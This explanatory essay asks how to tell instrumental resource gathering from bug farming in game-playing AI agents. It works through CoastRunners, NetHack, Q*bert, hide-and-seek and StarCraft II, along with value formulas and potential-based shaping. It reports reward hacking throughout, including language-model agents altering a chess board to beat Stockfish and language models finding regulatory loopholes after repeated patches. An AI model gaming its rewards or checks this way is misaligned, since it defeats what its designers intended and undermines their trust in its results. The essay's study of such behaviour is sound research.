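# Tests That Tell Instrumental Resource Gathering from Bug Farming in Game-Playing AI Agents

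## Why resource gathering in a game is hard to interpret

AI agents that learn to play games often collect things such as ore, gold, keys, weapons or points. The collecting may be a means to winning, or it may only exploit a fault in the game or its scoring. The two can look the same on screen, so interpreting the behaviour requires a way to tell them apart.

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect that aim well enough. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly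 knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way on the track and did not finish the race, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

### How a boat learns to go in circles

The boat learned by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more of them. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to choose its next action. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) formally defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. Designers choose the reward function, the rule that assigns the rewards, and it may not match what they want. An episode is one run of play, from a starting position to an end such as a finished race or a time limit.

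Most training methods do not simply add up the rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is a number a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training then pushes the policy towards the largest expected value of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In a worked example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

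The circling boat learned to loop because its reward function favoured looping over finishing, and the same sum shows how that can happen. Suppose (the figures are invented) that circling a lagoon gives one point every 10 steps for ever, while crossing the finish line gives a single bonus 100 steps from now and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰), or about 9.5 points. The bonus is discounted to 0.37 of its value, so it would have to be about 26 points or more for finishing to be the better policy.

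An exploit is any unintended way of obtaining reward. It may rely on a bug, which is a fault in the game or simulator that allows something its designers did not intend, such as passing through a wall, or on a loophole, which is a flaw in the reward function that rewards unwanted behaviour while the game works as built. The lagoon in CoastRunners was a loophole. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, because a loophole generally requires a new reward and a bug requires a repair to the game. They also concede that the distinction is not sharp, because rewards and game rules together make up the task. The CoastRunners agent, for example, would probably not have circled for ever under the same reward function if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon.

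DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a distant goal easier to learn. (OpenAI says the scoring came with the game.) Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that the reward for each step is the change in a fixed value assigned to the agent's position. A boat would then lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. But the targets reappeared, so the boat could collect reward from them again on every lap.

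### Four explanations of the same behaviour

The boat is an easy case, because OpenAI describes no use for the targets beyond the points. Most games are harder. Imagine a mining game in which the player digs ore, forges it into tools, and wins by breaking into a vault at the bottom of the mine. An agent stands at a seam on the second level and digs, and goes on digging. There are at least four explanations:

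- Gathering pays at once. The seam refills through a bug and every lump adds a point to the score, so the agent stays where it is. Repeating an exploit because each repetition pays directly is bug farming, and the name covers loopholes as well as bugs.
- Gathering is useful later. Ore earns nothing, but only a steel pick will open the vault, and a steel pick takes forty lumps. This is instrumental acquisition: getting something because it makes later reward easier to get.
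- Gathering has become an end in itself. The agent has forged its pick, nothing else in the game needs ore, and it still seeks out new seams and empties them. Gathering for its own sake is a learned tendency to collect even where collecting earns nothing and helps with nothing.
- Gathering is a fixed habit. The seam is gone, and the agent goes on swinging at bare rock. A fixed habit is a learned action pattern that does not respond to what the actions now bring about.

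Even the people who trained the agent can't determine why it gathers ore from the reward function alone. The function shows whether ore is meant to earn points, but it doesn't reveal bugs or show what the policy learned from the rewards it received. Many reward functions also give a small reward for gathering and a larger one for progress, so the agent could be gathering ore for the points it earns directly or for the progress it makes possible.

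Winning NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is so rare that researchers commonly train agents on the game score, which rises with killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents camped in the early levels and killed monster after monster, which raised their score directly. But human players also fight weak monsters early on, to grow strong enough for the deeper levels. From a short clip, a viewer could not tell whether an agent was preparing to descend or only collecting points. The agents did not then go deeper, which is evidence that they were not preparing to.

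Gathering for its own sake needs more explanation, since the reward function may never have rewarded gathering itself. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect policies to learn the goals that correlated most consistently with reward during training. If many tasks require resources, acquiring them will often correlate with reward, and training could reinforce acquisition as a goal. The paper illustrates how agents can learn an unintended goal with a toy game, Keys and Chests, in which agents collected many more keys than they could use.

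The people who write a reward function can also turn a means into an end, which is a different problem that produces similar behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a world with three states. The common state gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step. The goal gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the common state. A sensible agent passes through the intermediate state as quickly as it can. Suppose, however, that the reward function wrongly gives M/20 per step in the intermediate state. If M is 100 and a round trip takes 1,000 steps (again invented figures), passing through yields about 0.1 per step, while staying there yields 5. The best policy under the faulty reward is to stay there for ever, at a true reward of −1 per step, which is the worst possible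 result.

Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent trained with a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This was bug farming through a loophole, because the learned reward function was high on the ladder. The agent might seem to have come to value ladders for their own sake, but its behavior can be explained without a goal that its rewards did not contain.

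The distinction between gathering as an end in itself and gathering from fixed habit is the least settled. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy as planning towards a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcome. They consider it an open question how far present networks do this without an explicit model of their world, though they cite experiments that found some of the necessary elements. A network that has learned only to swing whenever ore is in view has no goal in this sense, but in a mine full of ore it would behave much like one that does. More than one explanation can also apply to the same agent, since ore can earn a point now and open the vault later, and the resulting training may also leave a habit.

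### Why the difference matters

Resource gathering by trained agents serves as evidence in a larger argument about whether AI systems will seek resources and control. The instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that things such as resources and survival help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Stuart Russell's short version is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If the thesis is right, there is reason to expect AI systems with quite different goals to seek resources and control. Ngo and colleagues cite, among other evidence, an experiment with text-based social games in which language models trained to maximize the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions.

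Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates the claim that resources would help with many goals with the claim that agents will pursue them. The first does not establish the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would still not rob a bank, because he has other values too. He argues that leading defences of the thesis fall well short of establishing the much stronger claim that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic and defends what it calls an important "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence, though not the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.

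An agent that digs ore to forge a pick, with no reward for the ore itself, is evidence on a very small scale for the thesis that agents seek resources as a means to other goals. If the agent digs because each lump earns a reward, its behavior shows only that reinforcement learning finds what is rewarded, which hardly anyone doubts, and that someone made a mistake in designing the reward or the game. That mistake is a serious worry, but it would be just as serious if the agent had learned to spin on the spot. Gathering for its own sake is harder to classify. It could lead an agent to seek resources far beyond any need, which would look like dramatic confirmation of the thesis even though an accident of training caused it.

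Researchers do not always distinguish power-seeking from exploiting a game. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), experiments often measure power-seeking as a tendency to elude human control or to beat humans by illegitimate means. In one of its examples, language-model agents playing chess against the strong program Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. Altering the board is plainly an exploit used to win a game, but it is much less clear that it is a bid for power.

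*Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes a systematic review that found strong evidence of agents exploiting flawed objectives. The review also found growing evidence of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. It found no clear example of full intentional power-seeking in the systems of its time. Moving a few cases of resource gathering from one of these categories to another would change that overall picture.

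Results can also depend on when in training an agent is tested. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tracked the language model OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The rate of instrumental behaviour was 25.0 percent before this training, 46.1 percent near step 200, and 11.8 percent at the end. A researcher who stopped at step 200 would have concluded that the training increased instrumental behaviour, although the full run reduced it. OLMo-3 was not learning to play a game, but testing a game-playing agent partway through training could mislead in the same way.

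### Three tests and where their evidence comes from

Three kinds of experiment could help separate the explanations. Researchers can patch the exploit by changing the game or the reward function, then see what the agent does next. They can change what the agent is rewarded for and see whether it keeps gathering. Or they can track the gathered resources and check whether the agent spends them on winning.

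Few experiments in the literature were designed to answer exactly this question, so much of the evidence comes from work with other aims. For instance, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had teams of agents play hide-and-seek to study the strategies that competition would produce. Evidence from such work tends to have gaps that matter here. Researchers who fix a bug to get on with their project have little reason to count what their agents gathered before and after the fix, or to keep a copy of the old network for comparison.

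## What makes gathering instrumental

The question of whether an agent is exploiting a bug or gathering for a purpose combines two questions. The first is whether the designers intended the mechanism that brings the agent its resource and its reward. The second is whether gathering earns reward immediately or only through some later use of what the agent has gathered. Any combination of answers is possible, which gives four cases.

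| | Gathering pays at once | Gathering pays only through later use |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers intended the mechanism** | Coins worth a point each in DeceptiCoins | Ore for a steel pick; the invincibility item in Alien |
| **Designers did not intend it** | Lagoon targets in CoastRunners; regrown shields in StarCraft II; phantom crafting in Minecraft | Ramps pushed out of the arena in hide-and-seek; the yellow mold in NetHack |

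*Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) presents several small games built to mislead game-playing programs. In one of them, DeceptiCoins, the coins score exactly as the designers intended. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent trained on the Atari game Alien, which has an item that makes the player invincible for a while. The agent fetched this item, then went to the place where enemies appear and collected rewards for eliminating them as they arrived.

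The bottom row includes StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields regrow because damaging them again earned more reward, and a Minecraft agent that triggered the reward for crafting without making anything it could use. It also includes the CoastRunners lagoon example, because loopholes, like bugs, count as unintended here.

An action can exploit a bug and also be instrumental. In the hide-and-seek experiment of Baker and colleagues, the hiding team used a fault in the physics simulation to push ramps out of the arena. Removing a ramp earned no reward by itself, but it helped the hiders later because the seekers could no longer use it to climb over walls.

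Dharna and colleagues describe a stranger example. An agent playing NetHack was supposed to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. It succeeded in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts by staying on the first level, where it hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations that change every monster's appearance at each step, and sooner or later one of them looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the reward function checked only whether an Oracle symbol was next to the agent. Seeking out the mold was fully instrumental, but it served to exploit a loophole.

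### What one more unit is worth

Anyone who knows the rules of a game and its reward function can calculate whether gathering pays at once or later. Write V(s) for the value of a state s, meaning the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can obtain from there. Then, for an agent deciding whether to gather one more unit of something,

worth of the unit = r + γ × [V(next state with the unit) − V(next state without it)]

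Here r is the extra reward that arrives with the unit, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies the bracket because the agent can't use the unit until the next step. The discounted bracket is the instrumental part of the unit's worth. In pure bug farming r is positive and the bracket is zero, while in pure instrumental acquisition r is zero and the bracket is positive.

Many real cases are mixtures. In SisterSaviour, another of the games by Anderson and colleagues, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1, but rescuing all the hostages gives the agent the power to defeat an enemy worth 14 points. An agent that compared only the immediate rewards would kill the hostages and then lose the game. The bracket can also be negative, as in one level of DeceptiCoins, where enemies cut off the way to the exit if the agent collects too much.

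### A mining game small enough to solve

In a simplified version of the mine, the agent can do one of three things at each step: wait, mine 1 ore, or, if it has at least 3 ore, spend 3 to win. Winning gives a reward of 12 and ends the episode. Ore itself gives no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

With 3 ore, the agent should pay immediately, so the state is worth 12. With 2 ore, it is one step further away, so the state is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The same discount applies at each step back to the start.

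| Ore held | Value of the state | Worth of the next ore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.748 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 9.72 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 |

The third ore, for example, is worth 0.9 × (12 − 10.8) = 1.08. All of that value is instrumental because r is zero throughout. A fourth ore is worth nothing because the agent has no use for it.

If we add a bug that gives 2 ore a step instead of 1, the agent uses it twice, has 4 ore, and pays on the third step. This raises the value of the start from 8.748 to 9.72. (Using the bug once and then mining normally would do just as well, since the win costs only 3 ore.) The first duplication is worth 0.972 and the second 1.08. All of this value again comes from bringing the win closer, so the agent is acquiring ore instrumentally even though it is exploiting a bug.

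In the next case, the bug stays in place and each ore also earns 1 point. Duplicating now earns 2 points a step, so duplicating forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. An agent that duplicates *n* times (at least twice) and then pays gets 20 − 8 × 0.9^*n*, which is 13.52 for *n* = 2 and always below 20, so the best policy never pays. Every state is worth 20, whatever the agent holds, so the bracket in the formula is zero. Duplicating is therefore bug farming, because its whole value is the 2 points it earns immediately.

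Both changes were needed to produce this result. With the ore reward but no bug, mining forever is worth only 10, so the agent still does better by mining three times and winning, which is worth about 11.46. In that case the third ore is worth 1.18, of which 1 is immediate and 0.18 is instrumental. With the bug but no ore reward, the agent also wins. A designer could fix the game by removing either change or by making the win worth more than 20.

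An observer could not distinguish the two agents with access to the bug during their first two steps. Both stand at the seam, duplicate ore, and end up with 4. They first differ on the third step, when one spends ore and the other duplicates again. In a real game, that difference may not appear until thousands of steps later, or until after the clip ends.

### Reward loops and shaping

Endless duplication is a reward loop, a sequence of steps that an agent can repeat for a net gain each time. Designers often create such loops by accident when they add shaping rewards. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which shaping rewards can be added without changing the optimal policy.

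Klassen (2016), a seminar talk on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem. A bicycle must travel along a row of positions to a goal that gives a reward of 100, and each step gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives +2 and a step back −1, so going forward and back gains 1 each time. Without discounting, a bicycle that repeats this forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

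The same thing had already happened in a simulation. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Potential-based shaping removes the loop. Write Φ(s) (phi) for the fixed value, or potential, of state s. Ng and colleagues proved that a shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged if a move from state s to state s′ earns

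F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the positions before the goal have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step forward still gains 3 but a step back now loses 3. A round trip therefore earns no net bonus and uses up two steps.

With discounting, each step adds γΦ(s′) and the next step subtracts Φ(s′), which is worth γΦ(s′) when discounted by one more step. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, all the potentials over a whole run cancel except the one at the start, so the total bonus is −Φ(start) whatever the agent does. Since the agent can't choose where it starts, the bonus gives it no reason to prefer one policy to another.

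Klassen explains the proof using Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except harmless rescaling, may make a worse policy optimal in some game, unless the designer knows more about that game.

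In the mining game with the bug, a potential equal to the ore held would fix the ore reward. Duplicating while holding k ore then earns a bonus of 0.9(k + 2) − k, or 1.8 − 0.1k. The first duplication earns 1.8 and the second 1.6. The bonus reaches zero at 18 ore and is negative beyond that. If the agent duplicates forever, its discounted bonuses and losses sum to zero. If it duplicates twice and then pays, it collects a discounted 3.24 in bonuses and loses 3.24 when it gives up its ore, which leaves the 9.72 from winning. The agent therefore pays and wins, even though the reward function also rewards gathering.

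This has an awkward consequence for the value formula. Suppose the designer sets each state's potential to its true value in the original game, which has no bug or ore reward. Klassen notes that every state is then worth zero under the new reward. An agent with 2 ore now loses 1.08 by waiting a step and loses nothing by mining. The best policy is unchanged and the third ore is still worth 1.08 more than waiting, but all of that value is now immediate and none of it is instrumental.

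So the split between immediate and instrumental worth depends on the reward function. Two reward functions with the same best policy can split it differently, and watching a perfect player in the unchanged game would not reveal which of the two it had trained on. A researcher who says that an agent gathers instrumentally should therefore say which rewards the claim is relative to, preferably those that defined success in the game before anyone added shaping.

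### Q*bert: a bug that needs preparation

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on it with an evolution strategy, a method that makes many randomly altered copies of a network, lets each play an episode, and averages the best into the next network. They made 798 copies in each round and, in their main experiments, averaged the top 50. The method used only the total score of each episode, so it had no information about which steps had earned that score.

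In one solution, the agent gathered some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, and the cycle began again. Points are usually just the reward, but here they also provided the life that the next jump used up, so they were partly instrumental, but only for keeping the loop going. A researcher who checked whether the agent used what it gathered would find that it did, and might wrongly conclude that it was working towards the next level.

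In another solution, the agent completed the first level and then hopped from block to block, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the blocks began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million within the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why. According to Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, players have reproduced the glitch in tool-assisted speedruns, which use software to help time moves. Stepping on certain blocks before the level changes makes the ending repeat and add to the score each time.

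If that account is right, the agent used ordinary play and some well-placed hops as a means to reach a bug, which it then farmed. Since "instrumental" and "bug farming" both describe this agent at different points in an episode, it is safer to apply the labels to particular steps than to whole agents. It is also harder to say that this agent missed the aim of the game than it is in CoastRunners, where the race has a finish line, because people play arcade games for high scores.

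### NetHack: three reasons to stay upstairs

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) shows why the agents that camped on the early levels are a less simple case of farming points than they appear. The organisers ranked entries by games won, then median score, then mean score. No agent came close to winning, so the median score decided the result. The organisers had some reason to trust the score, since winning human runs average 6.98 million points. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately try to win with a low score.

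Hambro and colleagues give another reason for staying near the surface besides the pursuit of points. The competition assigned characters in rotation, including weak ones such as tourists and healers, which were safer from dangerous monsters on the upper levels. Keeping these characters alive would raise an entry's median. Staying near the surface probably also contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because an agent that does not explore soon runs out of food.

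Another reason to camp is to prepare for later levels. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes how AutoAscend, the overall winner, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then went down rapidly. Every kill on the first level added to its score and made the character stronger for the descent, so both parts of the value formula were positive. Experience is not certain to help, however. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the research version of the game, notes that some human players put off gaining levels to avoid stronger enemies early on.

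Dharna and colleagues write that the agents learned to camp, but AutoAscend and the other two top entries were programs written by hand. RAPH, the best entry in the neural category, showed signs of being restricted to the first level. It used a trained network for fighting but hand-written rules for choosing between fighting, eating and exploring. In such entries, a person who had read the scoring rules may have made the decision to camp. Camping still exploits a loophole in the competition, but it is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does.

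Later work still trains on the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses the change in score at each step as its main NetHack reward, and reports a separate measure of progress because the score doesn't always track progress towards winning. This reward doesn't protect against farming, although it resembles a difference in potential. The agent keeps its points when the episode ends, so the rewards add up to the final score.

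### What is optimal and what a network has learned

The numbers in the mining game are all for a perfect player. Trained networks seldom play perfectly, and the Q*bert agent shows how far short they can fall. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran this agent's network 30 times with the same weights, varying only the start by up to 30 idle steps. It got a low score in 22 of those runs, and the average over all 30 was about 263,000 points, with a standard deviation of about 433,000. A perfect player could probably have reached the bug nearly every time despite the different starts, so the network had learned something narrower than "use the bug".

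Their other agents had similar gaps. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents dived to the bottom and shot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. They never learned to fetch more, although oxygen has great instrumental value because the submarine is lost without it. The Alien agent did learn to fetch the invincibility item, which was useful, but it could not detect when the effect had worn off, so its later behaviour did not track what made the item useful.

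An agent's choice to take an immediate reward also doesn't show that the reward is worth taking. All the programs that Anderson and colleagues tested fell for several of their traps, though which ones varied by program. An agent that takes the nearest coins may just be failing to look far enough ahead.

Replacing V with V^π, the value of continuing with the agent's own policy π, is one way to bring the formula closer to the actual agent. In the original game, where only winning earns a reward, an agent that mines forever will never win, so every state is worth zero under its policy. The third ore is worth 1.08 to a perfect player but nothing to this agent, which will never spend it. Researchers can estimate V^π without solving the game by running the agent many times from each state.

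Even this measures only what the gathering leads to, not what the network responds to. Suppose training always starts with no ore. One network learns to mine until it has 3 ore and then pay. Another, which has a memory, learns to mine three times and then pay. Both earn the full 8.748. If a researcher starts them with 2 ore instead, the first mines once and pays, while the second still mines three times before paying.

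## Fixing an exploit and training the agent again

Researchers who catch an agent exploiting a game usually fix the exploit and resume training, because they want an agent that plays properly. What the agent does next can also help explain why it was gathering resources, but this inference takes several steps, and most of them can fail.

### What a closed exploit can reveal

In a retraining test, the agent goes on learning after researchers change something. Suppose an agent collects ore through a bug, and its designers patch the bug and continue training. The argument runs as follows:

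1. The agent collects ore because ore makes later reward easier to get.
2. The patch closes one source of ore and changes nothing else, so ore is as useful as before.
3. The game has another source of ore, and the ore is worth the trouble of using it.
4. The agent can discover that source in the training that remains.
5. So the agent will start to collect ore from the other source.

Redirection is switching from a closed exploit to another way of getting the same or a similar resource. An agent that collected ore only because the bug gave it a point per lump has no reason to look for ore elsewhere once the points stop.

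Researchers want to infer the agent's reason for collecting ore from its redirection, which is harder than predicting redirection from a known reason. If ore from the other source also earns points, a bug farmer will go there too. An agent that gathers ore for its own sake will go there whether or not it has any use for ore. Redirection to a source that earns no points directly is therefore evidence against bug farming, but it can't show whether ore is a means or an end. A failure to redirect is also ambiguous, since the other source may take too much effort to use or the agent may never find it.

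The agent could respond to the patch in roughly four ways:

- It takes up ordinary play. This shows that training could undo the old behaviour, but not much else, because ordinary play may now pay best whatever the ore was for.
- It finds another source of ore. This supports instrumental acquisition, provided that the ore doesn't earn reward by itself and that the agent goes on to use it.
- It finds a different exploit that has nothing to do with ore. This suggests that ore mattered only for the reward it brought, and that training has moved on to the next flaw.
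- Its performance collapses. It may have depended on the ore and found no substitute, or it may have learned a routine too narrow to survive the change. With more training, a collapse can also turn into any of the other outcomes.

### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues includes several cases in which one team lost access to something useful, though they were not testing this argument. At each step, the hiders received +1 if they were all out of the seekers' sight and −1 if any was visible, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other reward was −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square, so agents received no reward for moving or locking objects.

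An episode lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and no agent received any reward. A hider that dragged a box in this phase gained nothing at the time, so the box was valuable only for its effect later in the episode. This makes the hiders' box collecting a clear example of instrumental acquisition.

The first exploit appeared in early versions of the game, in which the playing area had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders always won by using their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then put walls around the area and added the penalty for leaving it, and the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. This looks like redirection, because the boxes gave the hiders cover as the wall had. It was also ordinary play, since the designers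 had hoped the agents would use the objects this way.

Baker and colleagues compared versions of the game with and without walls, using one agent on each team and a randomized layout. Play developed through six stages with walls but only two without them. In the game without walls, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields, which is close to the original exploit. These were separate training runs, so they show which strategy each version of the game favours, but not what an agent would do after losing a strategy it had already learned.

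The main version of the game produced the six stages below.

| Stage | Episodes since the start | What the team acquires or denies |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run | From the beginning | No objects yet |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | About 25 million | Hiders acquire cover |
| Seekers climb in with ramps | About 100 million | Seekers acquire a way over the walls |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge and lock them | About 110 million | Hiders deny the seekers free use of the ramps |
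| Seekers surf on boxes | About 380 million | Seekers acquire another way over the walls |
| Hiders lock the boxes as well | Later | Hiders deny the seekers the boxes |

These counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report a figure of 132.3 million episodes for the default model to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps.

Box surfing relies on a flaw in the game's movement rules, which let agents apply a force to themselves even when they are not touching the ground. A seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp onto the box, and grabs the box while standing on it. When the seeker pushes itself forward, the box slides with it to the hiders' shelter, and the seeker jumps in. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, and OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies seen in the project.

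The hiders' locks had the same effect on the seekers as a patch. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so once the hiders had locked a ramp at the edge of the area, the seekers could no longer carry it to the shelter. The reward had not changed, and getting into the shelter was still as useful. The seekers eventually found another way in, using a box that earned nothing by itself. This fits the argument for redirection better than any other case in this section, although the seekers replaced a route and not a stock of anything.

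Box surfing also took about 270 million further episodes to appear after the seekers lost their ramps, more than twice as many as the agents had needed to reach that point. Both teams kept learning during that time, so the seekers that first surfed on a box had very different networks from those that first lost their ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes, but single hiders and pairs often ran out of time before locking them all. Pairs locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

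The hiders could also keep the ramps from the seekers by pushing them out of the arena, which worked if a ramp met a corner at just the right angle. Nobody could then use the ramp, even to climb onto a box. This exploit served the same purpose as the legitimate tactic of locking the ramps. An obvious experiment would be to fix the physics and see whether hiders that had been pushing ramps out went back to locking them.

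A simpler version of the game, with one room and one or two doors, comes fairly close to this experiment. The agents could lock boxes but not ramps, and the hiders pulled the ramp into the room with them before blocking the doors with boxes. They found another way to keep the ramp from the seekers, as an instrumental account predicts. Again, though, these agents had never been able to lock ramps, so they had no earlier method to give up.

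### Two exploits in StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of small battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. A battle ends when every unit on one side is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the agents. By default, the agents receive a shaped reward for damage, kills and winning, but a sparse option gives only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

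The agents that let enemy shields regrow were trained on the shaped reward, which counted damage to a shield as damage. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone enemy has 50 shield points and 100 health points, and that killing it wins the game and earns another 50 points. Killing it straight away earns 200 points. If the agents first strip the shield and let it regrow fully three times, they earn 350 points, before any discounting. They acquire nothing useful from the extra cycles, because the enemy returns to full strength each time.

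Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues about the other exploit, in which agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought fairly competently. Rewards rose during training, and the team had thought the agents were learning to fight by themselves. Running away earned no reward by itself, but it put the units under a better controller, so it was an instrumental use of a flaw in the software. The team changed the boundary rules to stop the built-in AI from taking over.

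Dharna and colleagues say the agents broke the simulator after the team patched the shield exploit, which would make this a case of agents finding a new exploit once an old one was fixed. Foerster instead places the escape in the "first experiments" without reward shaping. Without a shaped reward, agents earn no reward for damaging a shield, so there would have been no shield farming in those runs to fix.

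The two accounts are compatible if the team patched the shield exploit by dropping the shaped reward, or if Foerster meant the first unshaped runs after some shaped ones. Neither account describes how the team closed the exploit. The escape may also have come first, or the exploits may have arisen in separate lines of work and the compendium put them in order to make a story. The case is therefore poor evidence about what agents do after a patch.

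The shield exploit may never have been fully fixed. *UneVEn* (2020), a later paper on training teams of agents, describes a default SMAC reward that still counts changes in enemy shields. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, warns that regrowing health and shields can push the total reward above 20, its nominal maximum. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a proposed change to the SMAC code, titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal", as open and not merged.

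Even if the compendium has the order right, the escape would not be redirection. The agents found an unrelated way to raise their reward, rather than looking for shields elsewhere or for anything else that shields had given them. We would expect this if shields had mattered only as a source of points.

### Flowers in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is an adventure game in which the player may take tens of thousands of actions between important achievements. Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues reproduce, therefore rewarded his agent for novelty. His program stored shrunken images of the screen. Whenever the current screen differed enough from every stored image, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new image.

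The reward got the agent out of its starting room, but then it became stuck in one part of the first town, where combinations of moving water, flowers and people kept producing screens that counted as new. The agent could earn more by staying there than by walking to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. This ended the repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

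After the patch closed the loophole it had been farming, the Pokémon Red agent took up ordinary play. This appears to be the least informative outcome, but it also shows why the outcomes can overlap. New places still produced new screens, which still earned novelty reward, so by exploring, the agent was switching from a closed source of that reward to an open one, as a simple reward maximizer would. There is no sign that it had been collecting novelty for later use, because novelty has no use in the game.

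The result counts against the idea that the agent had come to watch flowers for their own sake, or from a habit it could not lose. It is weaker evidence if Whidden trained a new network instead of continuing with the same one, because a new network would have had no habit to break. The account does not include this detail.

### A hundred rounds of patching

A single patch tests only one alternative. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly patched loopholes while language models continued training. The models wrote plans to get the best outcome under a set of rules, rather than playing a video game or gathering a resource on screen. The 72 simulated settings included airline ticketing, credit cards and drug patents. In 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that regulators had later added to close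 loopholes.

In each round, the model read the rules and wrote a group of plans. A second language model translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out their effects and scored the result. The system turned every successful exploit into a written patch and added it to the list the model saw in the next round. A plan that broke a patch earned nothing, while one that complied earned 0.5 points, or 1 point if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more point depending on its rank within its group.

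In five of the settings, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores mostly came early, but the models kept finding new loopholes to the end. Many of the later plans used the same mechanism as before and only complied better with the patches' wording. Liu and colleagues conclude that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function itself. Most of the patches ruled out a visible form of the exploit without changing the reason it earned reward.

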